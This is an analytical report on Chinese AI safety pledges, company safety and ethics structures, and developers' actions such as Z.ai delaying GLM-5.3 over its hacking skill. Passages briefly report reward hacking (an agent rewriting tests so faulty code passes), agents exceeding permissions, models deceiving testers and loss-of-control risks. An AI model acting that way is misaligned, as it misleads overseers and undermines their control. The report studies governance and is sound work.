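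A later text, the Wuzhen self-discipline convention of November 2026, has eight measures, mostly about connecting agents and spreading their use. According to 崔, the safety measure includes risk assessment in advance, monitoring while the agent runs, controls on its behaviour and a "circuit breaker" (熔断) for abnormal situations. The founders also promise to share information about risks and deal with them jointly.

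A circuit breaker is the closest thing in these Chinese texts to the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments, because it takes effect once a limit is crossed. But it only stops an agent that is already running, which the company can then restart, and does not prevent the company from releasing a model.

The founders also differ from the companies that signed in December 2024. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of the 20 organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance's Douyin and the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi. DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are not among the 18. An umbrella body for internet associations organised the drafting in response to a government policy on agents that called for more industry self-discipline.

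Companies can sign such pledges quickly. By July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 others had joined a pact on how agents collect and use personal data, TechNode reported. The pact does not appear to address severe risks.

Some of what the pledges cover is now moving into law. In July 2026 the standards authorities approved work on a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents offered to the public, according to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The CAC is in charge of it, and China Mobile, which signed the 2024 pledge, is one of the three lead drafters. The standard is meant to turn general "red lines" into testable requirements. It addresses leaked information, agents that exceed their permissions, misuse of tools, and agents that depart from what the user intended. The last of these would not cover an agent that helps its user attack someone else's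 network, since the user intended the attack, but the rule on tools might.

### Do Chinese and Western pledges converge?

Singer argued in January 2025 that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the AIIA text, because the two were so close and sometimes identical in wording. Singer wrote that China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining an international one, because ideas with Chinese roots have more legitimacy at home. Singer's example was China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which came out two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

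The wording supports the claim that the Seoul commitments inspired the AIIA's. Seoul signatories pledge to publish a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", while AIIA signatories pledge to give information about its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both promise to use AI to address society's great problems. The Chinese drafters very likely consulted the Seoul text. However, they left out the "inappropriate" uses, which is typical of their changes elsewhere in the text.

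Singer overstated one of the similarities by describing both pledges as promising red-teaming "to identify severe threats". Those threats appear only in the Seoul text, while the AIIA clause on testing covers performance, safety and reliability in general. Concordia AI more carefully found the two pledges similar on transparency and safety research, with more emphasis in the Seoul text on defining critical thresholds.

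Singer acknowledged the missing thresholds and described the Seoul commitments as "fundamentally focused" on red lines and what companies do when a model crosses them. If that is right, the Chinese pledge leaves out the main part of the document it supposedly converges with. The two agree on how to organise safety work, with a team, tests and some openness, but not on when a company should give up a product, which is the only one of these promises that could cost it a great deal of money.

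CAICT itself seems to have understood Seoul mainly as a pledge about testing. Its 2026 report summarises the Seoul Commitments as a promise to complete certain tests before release, without the thresholds. In the same chapter, it presents the AIIA's benchmark as a response to content risks, and gives only foreign organisations as examples of testing against capability thresholds. (The new version of the benchmark, which came out in February 2026, does include frontier risks.)

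Singer suggested that red lines were omitted because they might look too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies are used to the state deciding what they may release. A company that needs the CAC's approval for a chatbot may see little point in publicly promising limits of its own. But filing with the CAC is mostly about content, not severe risks, so it doesn't make such promises redundant.

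The best evidence for convergence comes from CAICT's requests and advice to companies after the signing, rather than from the pledge itself. CAICT asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and referred to two safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its 2026 report, CAICT advises companies to set criteria for frontier risks that determine how much risk they will accept and how they develop their business. Such criteria would be very close to a Seoul threshold, but a company that ignores the advice does not break any commitment.

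Singer's hopes for the Paris summit were only partly met. Two more Chinese companies signed the Seoul Commitments, but Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek were not among them. Singer's other prediction, that AIIA pledges foreshadow regulation, has been more accurate. AIIA working groups did preparatory work for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the compulsory standard on agents came five months after the agent pledge. CAICT and the CAC may, however, have planned the agent pledge and the standard at the same time.

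The two sides may also be moving closer because the Western pledges are changing. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six American companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to maintain it, an independent outside assessor and an independent board committee. This account includes no threshold and no promise to hold back a model. Like the AIIA pledge, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and is mainly about organisation.

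The American companies promised to watch for cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical threats, and to let outsiders check their work. A Chinese pledge could add both commitments without adopting any thresholds. Naming specific dangers would also make it much harder for a company to meet its promise with only a content filter and a privacy policy.

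## Who is responsible for ethics and for safety inside the companies

The ethics rules require a committee and the AIIA pledge requires a safety team, but companies can decide how the two work together. ByteDance and Z.ai have revealed the most about their arrangements, which are very different. ByteDance has put its work on severe risks inside its research laboratory. At Z.ai, the ethics committee approves new models, and the company treats ethics and everyday AI safety largely as one subject.

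Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have to report on their governance every year. ByteDance is privately owned, and outsiders know about its safety work mostly from an internal email that reached the press, a job advertisement and news reports about reorganisations.

### ByteDance: a safety department inside the laboratory

On 13 October 2026, Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* reported that Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, was setting up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend, and preparedness means planning for dangerous abilities before a model has them. Yan Lin (严林) heads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed.

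The department's remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the AIIA commitments do not mention. Its staff will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests, train models to stay within limits, develop protective systems and monitor risks. They are also supposed to work openly with outside researchers and testers.

The next day, Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), Seed promised the department computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models. Testing and retraining a large model takes a lot of computing power, and without it a safety team could do little more than comment on other people's work. But the promise appeared in a job advertisement, and Seed has not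 yet shown that it has provided the capacity.

Yicai Global repeated a claim by the Chinese newspaper The Paper that Seed was the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a dedicated department of this kind. The claim may be true of separate departments, but other companies could have people doing the same work inside their model teams.

The advantage of putting the department under Wu is that its staff can influence how a model is trained, before the product is finished. The disadvantage is that Wu is also responsible for making Seed's models more capable. If a worrying test result threatened a launch date, Wu would have to weigh the risk against the delay. Neither the email nor the advertisement, as reported, gives the department the power to stop a release.

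On joining from Google in February 2025, Wu reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. If Wu still reports to Liang, the head of the safety department is two levels below the chief executive.

It is less clear who handles ethics. Seed moved its Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team into the new department. "Responsible AI" usually covers fairness, privacy and transparency, so the same department may now handle some of ByteDance's ethics work and its work on severe risks. But the department is not an ethics committee in the legal sense, and the reports on Seed do not mention one elsewhere in ByteDance.

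Two other ByteDance departments have names that could easily mislead an English reader:

- **Trust and safety** was responsible for platform policy and content moderation, according to The Korea Times (2025), which described it as a separate department from Seed.
- **AI data and safety**, which ByteDance formed in August 2026, ranks alongside Seed in the company. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. TechNode reported that it grew out of a data team and that its work includes finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data.

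None of these tasks is a test for dangerous capabilities. Cleaning data can make a model safer, for instance by removing instructions for making poisons, but the team's reported remit does not mention removing such material.

ByteDance signed the AIIA pledge through its cloud business, so its promise of safety teams applies to that division. The most serious safety team it has announced is in a different division.

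### Z.ai: an ethics committee that approves models

In February 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* #25, described the share prospectuses of Z.ai and MiniMax as a new way to see the "AI safety narratives" of major developers. "Narratives" is an accurate term because a company writes a prospectus to inform investors and to protect itself if they later lose money.

The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* reports that Z.ai's prospectus warned investors about content censorship, data security and restrictions on military use. The article is a weak source because it seems to confuse the money Z.ai raised with the value of the company. If its account of the warnings is right, they concerned the cost of complying with rules. That would be normal for a prospectus, since a regulator can quickly reduce a company's income by blocking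 a product.

Z.ai's first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), which covers 2025, describes a Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee with overall responsibility for ethics review, writing the rules and overseeing model development. The committee must approve a model before development and again before the service launches.

The committee deals with much more than fairness and privacy. At launch, it also drafts the service agreement, sets up complaint channels, arranges round-the-clock monitoring of public opinion and prepares a three-level emergency plan. Z.ai's ethics rules include procedures for monitoring "algorithm security", updating algorithms and retiring old models.

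Much of the work Z.ai describes under ethics is content control. The company has a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, gives extra weight to mainstream media in its training data, and aligns its labelling rules with "core socialist values". A "Blue Team" attacks the system to find weaknesses. In the same chapter, Z.ai cites both the 2021 ethical norms from MOST's expert committee and the generative AI rules that the CAC enforces. Z.ai therefore seems to run ethics and content *anquan* through the same procedure, even though the rules come from different authorities.

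A second body, the Security, Compliance and Technology Assurance Committee, has sub-committees for data security, information security and personal information. Its responsibilities overlap with the ethics committee's because its rules also cover algorithm security and content security. Z.ai's chart shows an unnamed chair and deputy chair, but not how the two committees are connected.

Z.ai's board-level ESG and Strategy Committee oversees both ethics and safety. The company lists "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security" as one of 22 important topics, with privacy and data security as a separate topic. The combined topic is good evidence that Z.ai's managers think ethics and AI *anquan* belong together. It is weaker evidence about daily work, because the same committee also oversees climate change and advises on major investments. The working group meant to carry out the company's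 ESG policies was still only planned.

Severe risks get little attention in this system. Z.ai bans the use of its technology for lethal autonomous weapons and says it filters content to prevent misuse for cyberattacks. Its chapters on ethics and information security do not mention biological or chemical weapons, or tests of whether a model could escape human control. Yet Z.ai has had obligations on severe risks since it signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024.

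Z.ai has said that it uses the internet company NetEase to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. NetEase may be more independent than Z.ai's own employees, but Z.ai still pays it. Someone at Z.ai also has to understand the results and act on them, and Z.ai does not assign that job to anyone in its description of its committees.

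### MiniMax: risk management under the lawyers

MiniMax has a more conventional structure. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes three lines of risk management. Business teams find and report risks, the legal team designs and coordinates the system, and internal auditors check that it works. The legal team collects information through interviews and questionnaires, tracks the most serious risks and plans how to reduce them.

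MiniMax's risk management system covers strategic, operational, financial, compliance, information security and ESG risks. It has no separate category for model safety or AI ethics, though a dangerous model could come under several of the existing ones. The board has committees for audit, remuneration, nominations and corporate governance. The company's list of 24 important ESG issues includes "product responsibility" and "business ethics and anti-corruption", but does not mention AI ethics or AI safety by name.

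The omission is surprising because MiniMax's apps Talkie and Xingye let people talk to AI characters, and emotional dependence on such characters is one of the risks that Chinese officials associate with AI ethics. Its own apps and other products brought in 67% of its revenue in 2025. The AIIA pledge also requires MiniMax to designate a leader for AI *anquan*.

MiniMax may well have an ethics committee and a safety team that its managers left out of the report's chapter on company-wide risk because they thought this was too much detail. The report was the company's first of this kind, and it covers 2025, before the 2026 Measures took effect. Still, the omission suggests that ethics and safety were not yet part of how MiniMax explained its biggest risks to shareholders.

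MiniMax earned about 73% of its revenue outside mainland China in 2025, so its lawyers have to deal with foreign rules as well as the CAC. That is a sensible reason to coordinate risk management through the legal team, but it is less able to judge whether a model has learned to break into computer networks.

### Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Ant Group

Much less information is available about the older and larger groups. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT wrote that Tencent and Alibaba had set up bodies for governing AI safety, but did not name the bodies or describe their powers. It gave them as examples after recommending that companies bring together specialists in algorithms, data and ethics. This suggests that the bodies' work includes ethics, though the examples may not fit the recommendation exactly. CAICT also thanked both companies for helping with the report,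 so it probably knew more about the bodies than it published.

CAICT was more critical of large companies in general, writing that AI safety usually belongs to one business department, although managing AI also involves the IT, research and legal departments. Its heading for the problem, 小部门难以撬动大集团, means roughly that a small department can hardly move a large corporate group. A safety team with an impressive title could therefore have little influence over a model developed elsewhere in the company.

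Safety work at Alibaba could fall to the team that develops its Qwen models or to the security staff of the wider group. CAICT described Alibaba as managing risk throughout a product's life, with checks on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. Issue #20 of *AI Safety in China* noted that Alibaba had published a report on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening.

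Alibaba may divide safety work according to what each task requires. Alignment requires access to a model during training, so the Qwen team probably does most of it. Content screening also protects products that use models other than Qwen, so it would suit a central security team. Either team could do the red-teaming. This is a guess based on the tasks, and Alibaba may have organised them quite differently.

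Alibaba has a strong reason to keep a permanent compliance team. ChinaTalk counted 67 Alibaba products and algorithms in the CAC's filing records, and three for DeepSeek. A few people could handle three filings alongside their other work, but 67 filings, with updates and questions from officials, require a standing procedure.

Baidu's known ethics body is the Technology Ethics Committee of October 2023, but its relationship to the people who test Baidu's models is unclear. Tencent now puts its AI principles under "AI safety and governance", which is consistent with CAICT's remark about a safety governance body but doesn't show who runs that body. The only evidence for Ant Group is its signature on the AIIA pledge.

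### The reporting lines side by side

A dash in the table means that the sources named in the row do not identify the body or person. The company may have disclosed the information elsewhere.

| Company | Ethics body | Model safety team | Common superior | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | — | Unnamed AI safety governance body | — | CAICT, January 2026 |
| Baidu | Technology Ethics Committee | — | — | Baidu's results, 2023 |
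| Ant Group | — | Promised, not identified | — | AIIA pledge, December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Technology ethics committee | Unnamed AI safety governance body | — | Company announcement, 2022; CAICT, January 2026 |
| ByteDance | — | Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, under Yan Lin, who reports to Wu Yonghui | — | Caijing, October 2026 |
| Z.ai | Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee | No team identified; NetEase tests for dangerous capabilities | The board's ESG and Strategy Committee oversees the combined topic | *Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, 2026; ChinaTalk, March 2026 |
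| MiniMax | — | —; the legal team coordinates risk management | — | *Annual Report 2025*, April 2026 |

No company's entry in the table lists both an ethics body and an internal team for severe risks, along with the people each reports to. Z.ai's entry comes closest on ethics, and ByteDance's comes closest on safety.

### Where a dangerous test result would go

These reporting lines would decide who heard about a test result like the hacking skills of the invented coding assistant.

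At ByteDance, the result would probably go to Yan Lin and then to Wu. Both should understand it quickly, and Yan's staff could retrain the model. An ethics committee elsewhere in the company would hear of the result only if someone at Seed considered it an ethics matter.

Z.ai's ethics committee must approve the service before launch, so it has a clear opportunity to refuse. This check works only if the committee receives the results of the dangerous-capability tests and has a member who can interpret them. The security committee might also consider a cyberattack its own responsibility. In its account of the two committees, Z.ai does not explain which would decide if they disagreed.

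At MiniMax, the business team would report a problem, and the legal team would assess how likely and serious the harm was. Serious events would go immediately to management. This procedure is reasonable once someone has recognised the danger, but questionnaires are much better at finding a missing licence than at finding a hacking skill that nobody has tested for.

### What companies buy when they buy safety

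Nick Corvino's ChinaTalk report gives a view from outside the large companies. Corvino contacted several sellers on the shopping site Taobao, posing as a start-up of Peking University students who had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The first conversations failed because Corvino could not answer the sellers' technical questions. With a better story, Corvino got some sellers to talk on WeChat about CAC filing.

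The sellers quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly US$2,000 to US$11,000) for filing a generative AI service. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days while the customer improved the model, and promised a full refund if the regulator rejected the application. The review would then take about four months.

The product on sale was mainly help with compliance. According to ChinaTalk, a filing includes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The model also has to answer or refuse thousands of sensitive questions correctly. Many local governments offer subsidies or cheaper computing to companies that have completed a filing, which can cover the fee. A start-up gets no comparable reward for checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

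Some firms sell more than filing services. RealAI, a safety company, also works on how models function internally and on loss of control, but it would not tell Corvino how many customers it had. BotSmart combines filing services with tests of "ideological alignment". It forecast that China's AI safety market would grow from 89 billion yuan in 2024 to 242 billion in 2028, at 22.3% a year. Corvino doubted the forecast. The forecast's arithmetic is also wrong, because that increase would require growth of about 28% a year.

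Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase also sell safety services, often as extensions of older cybersecurity products. Some of their safety experts may therefore work in sales divisions, serving outside customers.

Corvino's method was good for finding out what a small company would be offered, since the sellers thought they were dealing with a customer. But it relied on a handful of conversations, and the sellers had an interest in making the procedure sound difficult and could not speak for safety researchers at Z.ai or lawyers at Tencent. Corvino supposed that filing costs hardly matter to the major laboratories, which is plausible, but the conversations could not test this.

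Anyone surveying the companies' staff would have to ask about each risk by name, because the word *anquan* covers both content moderation and work on loss of control.

### Three ways to read the evidence

Z.ai is the best evidence that companies treat ethics and safety as one joint function. Its ethics committee reviews models, its ethics system includes rules on algorithm security, and its board oversees ethics and AI *anquan* as one topic. CAICT's remark about Tencent and Alibaba is weak evidence for the same reading. But Z.ai, much like SenseTime, has mostly combined ethics with content control and the safety of ordinary products. Z.ai's tests for dangerous capabilities involve an outside company, and its account doesn't show that the results reach the ethics committee.

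ByteDance is harder to classify. Moving the Responsible AI team into the new department could be the start of a joint ethics and safety function, led by safety researchers and with ethics as the smaller part. It could also be a convenient way to staff the department. If ByteDance disclosed that the same people prepare its ethics reviews, the first explanation would be much more likely.

One possible arrangement is that ethics and safety are separate functions under the same legal or security head. Z.ai's security and compliance committee and MiniMax's legal team could each play this role, but neither company has shown that they do. Z.ai has not placed its ethics committee under the security committee, and MiniMax has not identified separate ethics and safety teams for its lawyers to coordinate. ByteDance's team for severe risks reports to the head of research, which counts directly against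 this reading.

A common superior also has to be close enough to the work to influence it. Every department eventually answers to the chief executive, so finding Liang Rubo at the top of two reporting lines would prove very little. Finding an executive who reads both the ethics decisions and the test results before a release would be much stronger evidence.

ByteDance is best described as focusing on legal compliance and leaving frontier safety to researchers. Content moderation has its own department, while Seed's researchers handle severe risks. This description also fits the market that Corvino found, in which companies pay outsiders to get them through a filing. The law encourages this arrangement by requiring ethics review and filing but not most tests for severe risks.

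If Seed keeps its promises on staff and computing power, the researchers in its new department could do far more about severe risks than a committee of lawyers that meets once a month. But the researchers' authority depends on their own managers, whereas an ethics committee has a legal right to refuse a project.

The third reading is the most convincing for frontier safety, but it depends heavily on one company and on a department that was only weeks old in late 2026. For ethics and content control, the first reading fits better, mainly because of Z.ai. MiniMax could fit any of the three, depending on who works below the legal team.

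## What the signatories did after signing

ByteDance's safety department is too new to have a track record, but companies have had up to two and a half years to keep the promises they made in 2024. One Seoul promise is the easiest to check because it had a deadline and a public result. Checking most of the others depends on what the companies choose to disclose. In 2026 a few Chinese developers also acted on particular dangers of their models, whether or not they had promised to.

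### The deadline of February 2025

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI apparently did not publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, the deadline set in the Seoul commitments. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. They were judging the pledge as a whole, but a framework is its most visible part, so they are unlikely to have overlooked one.

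MiniMax and 01.AI have a partial excuse, since they may have signed only days before the summit. Zhipu had nine months.

Two editions of the same survey disagree on whether Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has published a safety framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress. The July 2026 edition, the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), lists it as unpublished, based on evidence up to 3 June. Z.ai confirmed this in its reply to the institute's questionnaire, where it chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The company would have no reason to deny publishing a document that counted in its favour, so the 2025 entry was probably a mistake.

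The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, and their position since October 2025 is less certain. Z.ai could also have published a framework after June 2026, although the press coverage of its most dangerous model that August does not mention one.

Z.ai told the institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable and beneficial. It said it had not published the plan because the field was developing quickly and many uncertainties remained. This is a weak reason, since every developer faces the same uncertainties and can revise its document later. Google DeepMind said in the same survey that it had just published version 3.1 of its framework.

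Z.ai also had a Chinese example to work from, a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 and that any developer of general-purpose models could adapt. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the framework sets red lines and earlier warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and models that copy themselves.

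Money and computing power explain little here, because a company does not need advanced chips to write down which test results would stop a release. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* argues that American limits on chip exports can make AI less safe by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing, and that could well be true of the tests themselves.

Some companies outside China are in the same position. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul Commitments by then, so even if all 12 were signatories, as many as eight signatories may still have had no framework. The French company Mistral, also a signatory, had published no framework by June 2026.

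### What 18 companies told CAICT

The AIIA pledge does not require a framework, but signatories promise to disclose their safety practices. CAICT began collecting these disclosures in March 2025. In January 2026, it wrote that 18 companies had reported on the six commitments by July 2025. CAICT and the AIIA published the results on a website they had set up.

By then five companies had joined the original 17 signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Four of the 22 therefore did not report, perhaps because some of the newcomers had not had time.

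The companies supplied 43 practices covering how they organise their safety teams, manage risk, set risk baselines, attack their own models in red-team tests and respond to emergencies. These subjects match the pledge well, but Concordia AI found the published summaries "relatively generic" and without detail on individual companies.

The website also has fewer than the 108 entries that eighteen companies would have produced by reporting one practice for each of six commitments. CAICT may have merged similar answers, which would be sensible for a guide to good practice but makes the website nearly useless for checking whether a company kept its promises. Readers cannot find out whether Baidu has designated a leader for AI *anquan* or what Huawei's risk baseline is. Even one company's baseline, published in full, would have helped to show how signatories understand *anquan*.

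CAICT's January 2026 report is more informative, because it gives examples from named companies. Several of them had signed the pledge:

| Company | What it did | Closest subject in the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Issued company guidelines on AI risks in infrastructure, services and applications | Risk management |
| iFlytek | Audited code and ran penetration tests on its training platform, model interfaces and administration pages | Infrastructure |
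| Tencent | Built a tool, AI Infra Guard, that checks 30 AI software components for weaknesses | Infrastructure |
| Ant Group | Put a "safety fence" around its assistant Zhixiaobao to recognise forbidden content, users' intentions and emotions | Model safety |

These four measures are useful against common problems. iFlytek's tests, for example, look for faults that would let an attacker into a training platform to steal data or tamper with a model. But none of the four would reveal whether a model can help someone make a weapon. CAICT's examples of models that deceive their testers all come from foreign organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research.

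It is also unclear how much of this the pledge caused. CAICT presents the four examples as good practice, not as results of the pledge, and large technology companies had obvious reasons to secure their systems anyway.

Nobody seems to have verified the disclosures. In July 2025, CAICT named testing and verification among its next steps, in an announcement that the security news site Secrss republished. Six months later, it still described controlled trials and cooperation with third parties as future ways to ensure that companies' disclosures were true. CAICT already runs a safety benchmark for large models, so it has some of the necessary skills, but it would also need interviews and internal documents to check whether a safety team exists and whether anyone listens to it.

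### The dispute over DeepSeek

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments, the 2025 Commitments Framework. The absence would be serious if DeepSeek had signed in December 2024 and then refused to sign again.

A published reply called their article highly misleading. Its writer argued that the second round was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so no company could have signed it yet. The writer added that DeepSeek and other large companies had reported in July 2025 on how they were carrying out the first pledge.

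The documents support the reply on the main point. No companies signed the framework, so Alibaba and Tencent are missing from it just as DeepSeek is. Concordia AI described the five new signatories as joining the original 17, so DeepSeek had not left the first pledge either.

However, the reply's description of the framework as a work plan goes too far. The framework contains seven commitments, which the members of CnAISDA adopt as their "code of conduct". The plan for further work is in CAICT's announcement of the framework. The two are easy to confuse because the announcement appears directly above the framework's text in the version that Secrss republished.

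DeepSeek's own report to CAICT is harder to confirm because CAICT's account gives the number of companies that reported but not their names. Only five companies had joined after December 2024, so at least 13 of the 18 that reported were among the original 17. DeepSeek was therefore probably among those that reported, as claimed in the reply. Because CAICT pooled the answers, outsiders cannot tell what DeepSeek said about its team or its tests.

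Judging by the framework itself, "absent" is therefore the wrong word for DeepSeek. The article's criticism would have been better supported if it had been broader, since no company had signed the new wording on misuse.

### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai took the clearest step of any Chinese developer on 14 August 2026, when it announced a new model, GLM-5.3, and said it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test it and strengthen the controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments.

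Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it came behind only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

The company had also been warned in June, when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the previous model, GLM-5.2, worried security researchers because it made advanced hacking skills cheaper and easier to get. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as American models with similar abilities.

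The delay resembles what signatories agreed to do in the Seoul Commitments. Z.ai identified a severe risk, limited access and tested further before release. But it announced the length of the wait from the start, which suggests that it had already decided to publish the weights unless the tests found something much worse. It also had not published a threshold, so outsiders could not tell which result should have made it wait longer or keep the weights private.

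The release went ahead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models most capable of hacking.

Z.ai argued that openness helps people defend against cyberattacks. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The best example supporting its argument came from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models had prevented them from helping.

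That example shows a drawback of strict limits, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks is not much use to someone under attack. The scanning is a weaker argument for publishing the weights, since Z.ai could have scanned other people's code while keeping the model on its own servers. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

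This also limits the emergency measures that Z.ai reported to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai said it had all five on the institute's list:

- the tested ability to return to an older version of a model worldwide within 12 hours
- the tested ability to restrict particular functions quickly
- at least one live emergency drill in the past year
- a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
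- 24-hour contacts with government agencies for specific risks, such as biological or cyber threats

If the answers are accurate, Z.ai is better prepared than its published description of its committees suggests, but its reply to the institute included no supporting documents. The first two measures work only on servers that Z.ai controls, so they would have been fully effective during the two weeks of restricted access but of little use against a downloaded copy afterwards.

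Another answer shows a gap in Z.ai's earlier testing. Anyone can retrain an open model for a harmful purpose, so a careful developer tries this before release to see how dangerous the result would be. Z.ai said it had done this for its then-current model, but only for deception and autonomy, although the form also listed cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. OpenAI told the institute that it had run such tests on biology and cyberattacks for gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

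Z.ai's ethics committee has to approve a service before launch, so it should have had a say in the delay. Axios describes the work with security partners but does not mention the committee. Security specialists outside the ethics procedure may well have judged the model's hacking skills, though a short news report is weak evidence of who was involved.

### DeepSeek's tests and Moonshot's limits

DeepSeek has tested its models internally for frontier risks, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter quoted in Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. Such tests would go beyond the AIIA pledge, but this one source is the only evidence for them.

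Some Chinese companies now publish such findings, although Chow noted earlier that only American ones did. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores, and the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. Concordia AI's brief of 15 October 2026 covered DeepSeek's methods for countering reward hacking in agents.

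The work is relevant to frontier safety because a model that has learned to fool an automated grader might learn to fool its human supervisors too. It also fits the 2024 pledge's clause on agents, but DeepSeek would have wanted to solve the problem anyway because customers do not pay for an agent that only appears to fix their software.

Moonshot was the last to act. By late October 2026 it had moved to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, a change that Concordia AI included in its brief of 29 October. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the release drew new attention to the debate over open and closed models.

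Z.ai restricted its model before releasing it, while Moonshot's curbs came more than three months after K3's weights became public. New limits on Moonshot's own service or in a later model therefore cannot affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded. They can still stop attackers who lack the hardware to run K3, the world's largest open model, as most attackers probably do.

### Did the pledges make a difference?

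Moonshot had signed neither the Seoul Commitments nor, by January 2026, the AIIA pledge. DeepSeek had signed only the AIIA pledge, and Z.ai had signed both. If the pledges were the main reason for these measures, Moonshot should have been the least likely of the three to act. But it may be one of the unnamed signatories of the AIIA's pledge on agents.

A simpler explanation is that the models had become good at hacking and governments had noticed. Axios reported that the American government seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models at the time of the GLM-5.3 announcement. A Chinese company with foreign customers had good reason to look responsible. In China, the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, according to the headline of Concordia AI's 10 September brief.

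That official interest was recent. After the Shanghai conference in July, Asia Society still judged that the Chinese authorities were mainly concerned with information security and content, and much less with catastrophic misuse. It thought cooperation against criminals using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects than proposals about loss of control. Similarly, two of the companies' three measures concern hacking.

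The pledges may still have had an indirect effect. For example, an employee at Z.ai who wanted to delay GLM-5.3 could have cited the company's signature. Only the company could confirm whether anyone did.

### The Western signatories

Most of the large American signatories published a framework as promised, but several then weakened the commitment that gave it force. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index had signed the Seoul Commitments. The table shows the Future of Life Institute's findings from June 2026.

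| Company | Framework | Weak points in the promise to hold back a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Weakened or dropped its pledge to pause on its own |
| OpenAI | Published | The same; its leaders can also override its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Published | The same; unclear which body could stop a release without the executives |
| Meta | Published | The same; thresholds that are hard to measure |
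| xAI | Published | No procedure links a crossed threshold to the decision on release |
| Mistral | None | No framework to assess |
| Z.ai | None | No framework to assess |

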